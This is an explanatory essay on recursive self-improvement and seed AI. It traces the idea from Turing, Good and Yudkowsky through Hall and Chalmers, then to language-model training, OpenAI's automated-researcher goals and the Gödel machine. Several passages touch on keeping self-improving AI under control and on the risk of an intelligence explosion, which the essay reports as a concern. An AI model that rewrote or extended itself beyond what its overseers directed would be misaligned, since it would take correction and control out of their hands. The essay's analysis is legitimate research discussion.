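# Recursive self-improvement as the central subgoal of AI: what a seed AI must do, and how much hardware and skill it needs

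## Where the idea came from and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements to itself make it better at producing further improvements. A program that finds a faster way to test changes to itself, then uses the saved time to find more changes, does this on a small scale. A seed AI is a system that people build to start such a process. It may begin well below human ability, provided it can understand and change itself well enough to keep improving. If a seed AI is possible, its builders have a much smaller job than it seemed, because they need to build only the initial system. People have argued on and off for some seventy years about whether it is possible and how much hardware and skill it would take.

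### From the child machine to the seed AI

Alan Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. In the last part of the paper, he discussed how to build a machine that could pass. He thought writing out an adult mind by hand would be far too slow, so he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain held "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with changes to the machine as the mutations and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change to fix it.

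So Turing's learning machine still needs a person to redesign it. He came closer to the idea of recursive self-improvement when he compared minds to atomic piles. In a pile below a certain size, a disturbance dies away; in a larger one, it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but he gave no answer and admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument. Much of the later debate likewise depends on whether each improvement brings more or less than one further improvement.

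Self-improvement was on the agenda of the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned for ten people to spend two months of the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, trying to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, "and improve themselves". Self-improvement is fifth in their list of seven aspects of the problem, in an entry of three sentences. They thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some existing schemes, which they did not name, deserved study, and that abstract work on the question was probably possible too. They did not present self-improvement as the route to the other six aspects.

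Later writers took up an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good held that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which machine ability grows rapidly because machines design better machines. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

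Good's inference starts from a machine already far above human level, so it leaves open how to build one. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a huge artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He also thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he offered no calculation. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would spend more than about a hundred million pounds.

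Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" a little before the documents that later writers usually cite appeared. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, used it in a subtitle and a section heading. Yudkowsky (1999), in a mailing-list reply, wrote "I was the person who invented the term" and explained that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described a system that would be "initially dumber than human", would redesign itself to become more intelligent, and would then use its added intelligence to redesign itself again. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined the term in its glossary as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement.

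In Yudkowsky's plan, the machine would redesign itself, a job Turing had left to the experimenter. It could also start below human ability, whereas Good had started with a machine far above it. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, but none had been built by either date. He listed access to enough computing hardware among the things the project had to secure.

By then the idea had a poor experimental record. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) reviewed half a century of programs that researchers had hoped would learn and improve without limit. Each had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level, and many in the field had come to call the hope the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepted that the experiments so far supported the sceptics, but he disagreed with them, mainly because the scientific community as a whole seems to keep improving its own methods without limit.

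### Hardware, software and the counting of operations

These writers disagreed early on about whether programming or hardware was the main obstacle. Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming" and expected advances in engineering to be adequate. McCarthy and colleagues conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they saw the major obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Good, by contrast, thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need vast numbers of parts working at the same time, as the brain has, and that it would be very expensive.

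Hardware is the physical machine, including its chips, memory, wiring and power supply. Software is everything the machine runs, both the instructions and the stored numbers they work on. A puzzle that Turing used for another purpose shows how improving hardware differs from improving software. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program that starts at 51 and tries every number reaches the answer, 81, on its 31st try. A machine twice as fast gets through the same 31 tries in half the time. Better software can reduce the number of tries. A programmer who sees that the answer must be a square number can have the program try only squares, so the original machine tries 64, then finds 81 on its second try. Researchers call this second kind of gain algorithmic progress, meaning an improvement in methods that gives the same performance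 with less computation.

Hall gave an example of a gain from hardware alone. If someone built an AI of human ability and chips kept improving at their historical pace for ten years, the same software would run a thousand times as fast on machinery of the same price, and could read an average book in a second. Hall distinguished this speed from greater intelligence, because a faster machine reaches the same results sooner but may not be able to reach any new ones.

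The unit for counting computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP measures an amount, like miles, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures a rate, like miles per hour. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second, performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day of 86,400 seconds. (The chip's speed and the figures in the next paragraph are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.) Estimates of the brain's computing power are rates, while the computation used to produce an AI model is an amount, so comparing them requires specifying a length of time. The figures range so widely that writers usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

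Training compute is the number of operations needed to make a model, and inference compute is the number needed to run it afterwards. Suppose a company has 10,000 of these chips, which together run at 10^19 FLOP/s. If its new model needs 10^26 FLOP of training, training takes 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months. Suppose one copy of the finished model needs 10^15 FLOP/s to work at about the pace of a person, which is what a single chip supplies. The company can then run 10,000 copies on the same chips the day training ends. This matters for self-improvement because if a model can do useful research on AI at all, its makers will have many such researchers from the start.

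### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Most AI systems that now do research or write software use one as their main component, and developers build these systems in three layers.

The first layer is pretraining. Engineers collect and clean an enormous body of text and pass it through a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The network predicts the next piece of text, and the training program compares the prediction with what came next and shifts every parameter slightly so that the prediction would have been better. The introductory guide *Understanding AI* compares the parameters to knobs and the procedure to a loop that runs many times. Two versions of Llama, Meta's openly released family of models, have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. At the common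 16 binary digits per parameter, the larger one takes up about 10^12 binary digits. Turing would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 to play the imitation game well.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text fluently but does not consistently answer questions or finish tasks. Developers then train it to do so by showing it good answers, having people or other models rate its answers, and setting it problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. This training adjusts the same parameters, using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material.

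The third layer is ordinary software around the model. The essay *How AI Works* gives the example of ChatGPT, a product built on a model, and GPT-4, which is a model. The surrounding program passes a request to the model, runs any code the model writes, returns the results, stores notes for later, and may start more copies of the model to share the work. With enough of these tools, the model can work through hundreds of steps without a person, and developers call the whole system an agent.

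An AI system could help change each of these layers, but some are harder to change than others. The surrounding software is the easiest, because it is plain program text of the kind that language models already write, and testing a new version may take only minutes. Further training is harder, because although a system can write practice problems, grade answers and propose new training methods, someone has to pay for a training run to find out whether a change helped. Changes to pretraining, such as better data or a better network design, may bring the largest gains, but they are the most expensive to test at full size. They also produce a new model, so the system has built a successor more than it has altered itself. All three layers depend on chips, which an AI system can help design but a factory still has to make.

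The parameters, which hold most of what a language model can do, are a harder case. So far nobody, human or machine, knows how to make a model generally more capable by reading through billions of numbers and editing them one at a time. By contrast, the intelligence of the seed AI imagined in the 1990s was supposed to lie in source code that it could read and rewrite. Yudkowsky expected the work to need a great deal of brilliant programming and rejected the view that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would be enough, but language models owe much more to that approach than to his. Turing came closer when he predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

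### The two questions

The first question is whether self-improvement is the central subgoal of AI, the one task that would lead to the others once solved, or one ability among many, as it was on the Dartmouth list. The second is how much a self-sustaining loop of improvement would require. The hardware threshold is the least computing power on which such a loop could run, and the software threshold is the least skill at AI research with which a system could keep it going. Ample computing power might make up for a lack of skill, or the reverse.

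Both questions became practical in 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the company had set this goal in October 2025. OpenAI now aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

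## The argument that self-improvement is the central subgoal of AI

The case for putting self-improvement at the centre of AI joins Turing's reasoning about the child machine to Good's reasoning about machines that design machines. It has four premises:

1. Writing an adult mind by hand would cost too much.
2. The machinery that lets a mind learn is much smaller than what the mind ends up knowing, so people could write that machinery instead.
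3. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so a sufficiently capable AI could do it.
4. An AI that improves itself gets better at making improvements, so the gains feed back.

If all four hold, builders should aim for the smallest system that can continue improving itself, and leave the rest of the work to it.

Premises 1 and 2 are about learning, while premises 3 and 4 are about self-improvement. A person can accept the first two without believing that any machine will ever redesign itself. A machine that learns very well is therefore good evidence for premises 1 and 2 but only weak evidence for 3 and 4.

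### Writing a mind by hand

Turing supposed that a good player of the imitation game would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage, and he wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. He estimated that sixty people could write the program in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working 365 days a year, they would produce about 1.1 × 10^9 digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50) in 3,000 person-years. Turing assumed that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Hall estimates this at a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the labour of programming by hand.

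This comparison understates the work the child machine would take, because it leaves out writing the child's program and the failed attempts Turing expected. Three thousand years of labour is also feasible, since a company with three thousand programmers could supply it in a year if the work divided neatly. Hall thought a billion digits was probably too few, but that the estimate of labour was not far-fetched with modern tools.

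Hall has a better reason for starting with a learner, one that doesn't depend on the cost of programmers. An adult mind can still learn, draw inferences and form new concepts, so anyone programming one has to program those abilities at some point. They might as well program them first and let the machine learn the rest. In Hall's view, AI researchers had spent fifty years doing the opposite, and were close to having a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow.

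### How small a learner can be

Turing only hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism, but the size of the human genome gives that hope some support. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, notes that 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify a system that learns and reasons. Those 6 × 10^9 bits also have to specify the rest of the body. Yudkowsky puts the number of synapses in the brain, the connections between nerve cells, at about 10^14. Storing even one bit for each synapse would take more than ten thousand times the genome's capacity, so most of the detail in an adult brain must come from growth and experience.

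A short description may still be very hard to find. Yudkowsky describes human intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and blames many of AI's failures on the search for a single simple principle. Evolution took a very long time to produce those 750 megabytes. Hall accepted that the program for learning might be as small as Turing thought, but writing it seemed to require a cleverness that "has eluded us all these years".

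Another argument is that a small learner capable of learning anything, including how to design AI, cannot exist. No learner can predict anything without making some assumptions, which researchers call an inductive bias. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and expects 8, for example, has assumed that the pattern is simple. A strong bias lets a learner learn quickly from few examples, but it also limits what the learner can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck on a solution that is only better than similar ones. A weak bias makes learning too slow for sizeable problems, so on this view any learner quick enough to be useful has a limited range.

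Hall replies partly with Ray Solomonoff's proof that a certain ideal method of prediction will find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry out the method in full, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations, and the proof rules out any theorem that all learners must stop at the same fixed level. A good approximation might still need an impractical amount of computation. Hall's more practical reply is that people acquire much of their bias from experience, and different people acquire different biases, so a community can try many until one fits. Most geologists once had the wrong bias for understanding continental drift, for example, but Alfred Wegener had a better one.

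### Whether a capable AI could design AI

The premise about designing AI is true by definition for Good's ultraintelligent machine, because Good defined the machine as better than any person at every intellectual activity. A seed AI starts out much less capable, so the premise could easily be false for it. Hall's argument from animals shows that a mind can learn a good deal without being able to design its equal. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and many predators teach their young to hunt, but chimpanzees "will never create even a chimp-level AI".

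Hall extends the argument to people, who learn quickly in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No person has ever shown runaway self-improvement. Even if people build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that would show only that human intelligence can produce its equal. The machine might also be able to produce only its equal.

Matching an ordinary person's intelligence may not be enough for self-improvement either. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) gives the example of a machine that could do any job around the house. It would have a kind of general intelligence but, like many people, might be no use in an AI laboratory.

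Yudkowsky answers that if people can build an AI and improve it to their own level, then improving AI is a problem that human-level intelligence can solve. To insist that a machine at that level could never learn to do it would be "the height of biological chauvinism". This argument is persuasive for a machine that matches AI researchers, but not for one that matches the average person. Yudkowsky also expected machines to have an advantage at programming. People have no sense organ for code, so he compares a human programmer to a blind painter. Designers could build such a sense into a machine, which might then beat people at programming before it matched them in general intelligence.

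In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states the premise without mentioning general intelligence. He asks only for some ability G such that a gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. A second ability, H, will grow too if it rises along with G. G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning that people care about.

This version is easier to satisfy, because a machine could be poor at most things and still have enough G. But it needs evidence about G. A better programmer can write better code for training the next model. Whether the next model is a better programmer also depends on the data, the chips and the ideas behind the training, and programming ability may do little to improve some of these.

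### Whether the gains feed back

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into steps, from "AI", a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, to "AI+", one more intelligent than any human, to "AI++", one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. To get from AI to AI+, he relies on an "extendible" method, one that people or machines can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a human brain in detail is not clearly extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate simulation is just a closer copy of the same brain. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because someone can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

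The need for an extendible method bears on the fourth premise, about feedback. If the method that produced the first human-level AI is extendible, it can be improved to produce more capable AI. This does not support the premises about learning, because Chalmers thinks an AI that people programmed directly would be extendible too, as almost every program is. (He doubts, for other reasons, that direct programming will produce human-level AI.) It also does not establish that the machine would do the extending. Human engineers could keep improving a learning procedure for decades without any help from the systems it produced.

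Chalmers needs a stronger assumption to get from AI+ to AI++. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which says that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail, with a 10% gain leading to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to no more than about 21%, however many generations follow.

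In both series every machine builds a better one, so showing that AI can improve AI does not establish which series the improvements follow. That also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. It is therefore safer to compare machines by what they can do, such as how fast they make discoveries, than by an intelligence score.

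The early experiments looked much more like the shrinking series, which is the evidence behind the charge of a "bootstrap fallacy". In Hall's account of the attempts at a general learner, programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their makers had defined, and programs with a wider range "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO came closer than most before it too stopped making progress. Automatic programming, in which programs write programs, was a strong branch of AI for its first quarter-century and then largely disappeared. Its main surviving form, which evolves programs by variation and selection, reached the same limit.

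Hall accepts all this as a fair description of particular machines but questions whether it applies to every possible one. He uses the word "universality" for a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and looks for signs of it outside computing. One possible sign is evolution, which searches for improvements by trial, much as the failed programs did. By the same logic, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, something must have kept the search manageable as organisms grew more complex. Another possible sign is humans, who share nearly all their genes with chimpanzees yet have spread over the whole planet. In 2007, about as many humans were born every eight hours as there were chimpanzees in the world. Hall thinks only a difference in kind can explain so large a gap, and that an open-ended ability to learn would be enough.

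Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. A single scientist has a slow memory, grows old and dies, and may cling to a mistaken theory for life. But the community keeps what its members learn and replaces theories that fail, and Hall sees no upper limit on what it can learn in the long run. He concludes that if people can build one machine with human ability, they can build a community of such machines, which could improve without limit.

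Science is good evidence against a fixed ceiling on learning, since it has gone far beyond anything human brains evolved to deal with. It is weaker evidence for runaway growth, because the number of scientists and the quality of their instruments also grew enormously over the centuries in which science sped up. The record therefore doesn't show how fast a community of constant size would have improved through better methods alone. Scientists also have to wait for experiments. Hall himself expected any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined, because it would need a whole community of machines as capable as research scientists.

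If Hall is right that unlimited improvement takes a community of that kind, the smallest system that can keep improving without people is much larger than a child machine.

### What has to come first

Yudkowsky invented the term "seed AI" but reached a similar view about the order of events. In the 2002 paper he called self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He expected human programmers to do nearly all the useful work in the early stages, because a weak AI makes weak improvements to itself. He did not think anyone could "rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", though self-improvement might achieve a great deal with an intelligent one.

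Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes. An improvement that matters little by itself may matter a great deal if it makes the next one possible. An AI with too little intelligence uses up the improvements it can see before it becomes able to see new ones. Yudkowsky therefore recommended that researchers aim for general intelligence first. He allowed that this might not be strictly necessary, since evolution had produced general intelligence without having any itself.

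Loosemore sets a similar threshold. An explosion begins when a well-qualified machine "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory", AGI being artificial general intelligence, an AI with the broad range of human abilities. Until then, the pace of research depends on how fast and how deeply humans can think. Chalmers is more open to an early start, noting that a system well below human level could in principle begin the process if it were good at improving itself. But humans are the clearest example of a system with that ability, and he does not find it obvious that anything less intelligent has it.

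The original appeal of a seed AI was that people could stop building early and let the machine do the hard part. If general intelligence has to come first, people do most of the hard part themselves. Yudkowsky explicitly pursued general intelligence as a means to seed AI, and seed AI as a means to AI that surpasses humans. Self-improvement is then the central subgoal for someone who wants superhuman AI, but it may not be needed to build a machine that can do what people do.

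The argument therefore depends on how good an AI has to be before the improvements it makes to itself matter. If a narrow and rather stupid program could start the process, researchers would be wasting effort by working on anything else. But if starting it takes a machine as good as a professional researcher, they first have to find another way to build that machine.

### What deep learning did to the argument

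Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, produced the language models of the 2020s and settled most of the argument about learning. These models learned chemistry and French grammar in training, without anyone writing them out. Turing was right that the machinery for learning could be much smaller than what it learns. A bare version of the program that trains a language model fits in a few hundred lines, while the larger Llama model's parameters take up about 10^12 bits.

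He was wrong to assume that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The inductive-bias argument helps to explain why: a network with few built-in assumptions can learn almost anything, but it needs a vast number of examples. Such methods worked once developers had enough text and chips, although Hall's sceptics had thought they would fail on any problem of serious size.

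Turing foresaw that a learning machine would need more than rewards and punishments, because these can convey no more information than the number of them given. He wrote that a child who had to learn a poem with a blow for every wrong guess "would probably feel very sore indeed". He wanted an additional, "unemotional" channel for teaching. Pretraining supplies one, because every piece of text shows the network the right continuation, which is much more informative than a yes or a no.

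Deep learning also strengthened the premise that AI can design AI, in a way that Hall did not expect. In 2007 he called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of the field, and predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming was among the first professional skills that language models acquired. Yudkowsky was closer in expecting machines to be unusually good with code, but he had in mind giving them a special sense for it. The models instead learned by training on large amounts of human-written code.

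None of this required a model to redesign itself. For each new model, people designed the network, chose the data and decided what to reward. The models' breadth came from training on human writing. The history of deep learning is therefore strong evidence for learning over hand-coding. It also counts against the idea that researchers had to solve self-improvement before they could get broad ability, though not against self-improvement as the next step. Deep learning is plainly an extendible method in Chalmers's sense, since larger training runs and better techniques have repeatedly produced more capable models, but for most of that time people made the improvements.

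### What OpenAI is aiming for

OpenAI now wants machines to take over more of that work. On a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. He called them the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that when someone asked when AGI would arrive, Altman said the term had become overloaded and gave the 2028 goal instead of defining it.

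OpenAI has described the 2028 system in different ways. In The Decoder's account of the livestream, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented it as a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects. Fortune (2026) adds that it could set its own research questions, whereas the intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Altman and Pachocki were more cautious in a plan they published in June 2026. As 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) summarises it, they thought that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the research alongside OpenAI's staff. Such a system could greatly speed up research while people still chose the problems, but it would fall well short of a seed AI that carries on without them.

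OpenAI does not treat full recursive self-improvement as a settled aim either. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had met the intern goal, says that automating research could make AI cheaper and help make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It adds that these reasons for automation "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that the company does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he therefore calls for "extreme caution".

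The feedback premise also has support outside OpenAI. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts thought automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Twenty of them rated it a severe and urgent risk. The group is small, and experts who think an explosion could happen don't necessarily think it is likely.

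Other people in AI think the point of the field is to make useful tools. A program that reads X-rays or drafts contracts is worth having whether or not it can improve itself, and if its makers leave it unchanged, it is easier to test than a program that keeps changing. Some researchers accept that AI should help to improve AI but want humans and machines to do the research together. OpenAI's June plan also includes tools. After the automated researcher, it lists the goals of speeding up the economy and giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

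In 2002 Yudkowsky called "tool-level AI", in which programmers specify the behaviour directly or the program learns in a single domain, "highly overrated" as a step towards anything more. He may have been right about the programs he had in mind, which were much narrower than a language model. But companies now sell much broader tools, and the most useful of them write software. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, including Codex, which the company also sells to programmers outside AI. A company that wanted only to sell good programming tools would end up building much of what an automated AI researcher needs.

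## What a system must do to count as a seed AI

How capable an AI must be before its improvements to itself matter depends on what it has to do. The short definition of a seed AI gives no way to check whether a particular program is one. It is easier to look for the separate jobs that such a system has to do in every round of improvement:

1. Hold a usable model of its own workings.
2. Propose a change to itself.
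3. Test whether the change helps.
4. Keep the change, so that later rounds inherit it.
5. Do the next round better because of it.

This list combines two recent ones. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists self-modelling, self-simulation, self-evaluation and self-modification. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, uses "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. It writes one round as X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k)), where X is the thing that changes, I is the improver, Φ is the feedback the improver uses and k is the round number. Ordinary improvement changes only X, while recursive self-improvement also improves I.

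### What fails when one of them is missing

A program starts to model itself when it can detect, for example, that it is using a certain rule of thumb. The self-model is better if the program can predict what the rule will lead to, and better still if it can act on the prediction, such as by giving more computing time to a process that has produced useful ideas in similar situations. Yudkowsky points out that a symbol with the program's own name does not give it knowledge of itself, just as a symbol called "hamburger" does not give it knowledge of hamburgers.

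Without a model of this kind, a system can change itself only by blind trial and error. Evolution works that way, so a self-model may save an enormous amount of time without being strictly necessary. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that below some level of self-modelling, a system's attempts to improve itself stall or make it worse, while above that level improvement can continue. They were inspired by the mathematician John von Neumann, who held that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues argue that their condition is necessary within a formal model of self-modifying programs, but they note that whether it applies to language models is a separate question.

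Yampolskiy (2015) objects in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that a complete self-model is impossible, because a system would need all its memory to model itself and would have none left to record what the model predicts. Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine avoids part of this problem. It has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates the blueprint, a controller that runs the two in order, and a blueprint of all three parts. The copier treats the blueprint as data, so the blueprint doesn't have to contain a blueprint of itself. A self-model can also be much coarser than the system, and Zhang and colleagues do not require it to copy every parameter.

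Yampolskiy's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a system may not be intelligent enough to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. As a system grows more complex, the intelligence needed to understand it may grow faster than its own intelligence. Von Neumann's blueprint shows that a machine can store a description of itself, but understanding that description takes much more. Zhang and colleagues say current language models have "quasi-introspection", meaning that they can monitor themselves to some extent, but full access to their own workings has not been shown.

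A system that models itself but cannot propose changes to itself is only a diagnostic tool. People are partly in this position. Someone may know that they forget names, but they cannot think of a change to particular neurons that would fix it, let alone make the change.

Without the test, bad changes accumulate along with good ones, and a poor test is nearly as bad as none. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often made it worse. Yampolskiy gives the example of a change that makes a program better at chess but worse at poker, which is an improvement only under some rule for weighing the two. He also worries that small errors with no visible harm at first can build up over many generations until they damage the system's ability to judge its successors.

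A system may find an improvement but fail to keep it for later tasks. When a model criticises and rewrites its own essay, the essay gets better, but the model that writes the next essay is unchanged. Liu and colleagues count this as improving an output. They call an improvement "persistent" only if it changes something that later tasks reuse, such as the model's parameters or the software around it.

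Most systems fail at the last job on the list. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions for a machine, and an optimizing compiler also makes the result run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can work on its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass makes it perhaps 20% more efficient, the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. This compiler does everything else on the list, if crudely, but making it faster only lets it produce the same translations sooner and doesn't help it find new kinds of improvement.

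### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky distinguishes the thing that makes improvements from the stock of results it works on. He gives two cases of weak self-improvement, in which the improver stays about the same while the stock grows and the results in it help one another.

In the evolution of human ancestors, natural selection improved their genes. Each adaptation for intelligence or language made further adaptations possible and more valuable, so development accelerated, although the process of selection itself did not improve. In human culture, the brain adds to a stock of knowledge. The brain has hardly changed since modern humans appeared, but culture has grown exponentially because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge.

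A seed AI would be a case of strong self-improvement because its accumulated results include its own design. Improving that design makes the AI more intelligent, and the more intelligent AI then looks for the next improvement.

Weak self-improvement need not be slow or small, since it took people from stone tools to computers, and strong self-improvement need not be fast. A seed AI begins with a very poor improver, while culture began with human brains, so Yudkowsky does not think the history of culture sets a minimum speed for a seed AI's early progress or a maximum for its later progress. He expects the feedback to depend on how much of the system the AI has already worked on. An AI that has rewritten only its memory search can use a gain in intelligence to improve that search again, and little else. If it has rewritten most of its parts, it can use the same gain to improve all of them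 again.

His classification of culture is debatable. It works if the improver is the brain, but people also invented writing, statistics and the controlled experiment, which made them better at finding things out. If the improver is the scientific community with its books, instruments and methods, as in Hall's argument, it has been improving itself for centuries. So whether a process is weak or strong depends partly on what counts as the improver.

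### The epochs

Yudkowsky expected an AI to move gradually from weak to strong self-improvement. He called the stages epochs and described them on several separate scales, two of which matter most here.

| Epoch | What the AI understands of its own code | Who drives the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| First | It can rewrite code without changing the underlying method, like an optimizing compiler | Programmers; the AI helps no more than an ordinary compiler would |
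| Second | It can exchange methods that serve the same simple purpose, such as two ways of storing a list | Programmers; the AI improves a few parts but does not noticeably speed up the work |
| Third | It can connect the usefulness of a mental process to a particular algorithm, so it can invent and test new ones | The AI does a significant share of the work, but overall progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity |
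| Fourth | It can trace intelligence as a whole down to its code and stored data, and add a new process that contributes to it | The AI and the programmers make similar improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

An AI may advance faster on one scale than on the other. Yudkowsky also stresses that an AI able to invent an algorithm may well invent a worse one than its programmers already have. The table ends where he stopped, but he named the obvious next stages, in which the AI contributes as much as the programmers and then more.

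Language models have not followed this order neatly. In 2002, Yudkowsky thought even the second level of understanding was beyond existing AI. Current models manage it easily in ordinary code, and they can also invent and test algorithms. But no model can trace its abilities to particular parameters, as the fourth level requires. Developers have given models a good deal of research work anyway, so an AI can evidently do much of that work without understanding itself deeply.

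### The Gödel machine

The most exact description of a strongly self-improving program is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical statement can refer to itself. The machine may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It works like this:

1. The builders install a problem solver, which can be a poor one, and a second program that searches for proofs.
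2. They also give the machine a set of axioms, the statements from which its proofs begin. These describe how the hardware works, what the machine's program is at the start, what the builders know about the environment, and what counts as reward or cost.
3. The axioms define the machine's goal, or utility, as u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]. This is the total reward it can expect between the present moment t and the end of its life T.
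4. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher looks for a new piece of program, called a switchprog, together with a proof about it. The proof has to establish that u(run the switchprog now) > u(leave the program alone and keep searching).
5. As soon as the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the switchprog, which can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

The inequality in step 4 compares making a rewrite now with waiting for a better one. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected reward from 100 to 110, but the machine could expect 115 by letting the searcher continue. The value of leaving the program alone is then 115, so the inequality is false and, provided the axioms are consistent, the searcher cannot prove it. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning better than waiting for any alternative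 it might find later. This holds only relative to the machine's axioms, its utility function and the proof searcher it has at the time.

The same inequality removes the need for a separate program to improve the improver, another to improve that one, and so on. A rewrite of the proof searcher affects every later rewrite, and a proof that the rewrite raises total expected reward already includes those effects.

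The Gödel machine has a self-model in its axioms, a source of proposals, a very strict test and a way of keeping changes. It can also become better at improving itself, because it can revise its proof searcher. The theorem does not guarantee this, however, and a Gödel machine that never finds a proof will keep running its original program.

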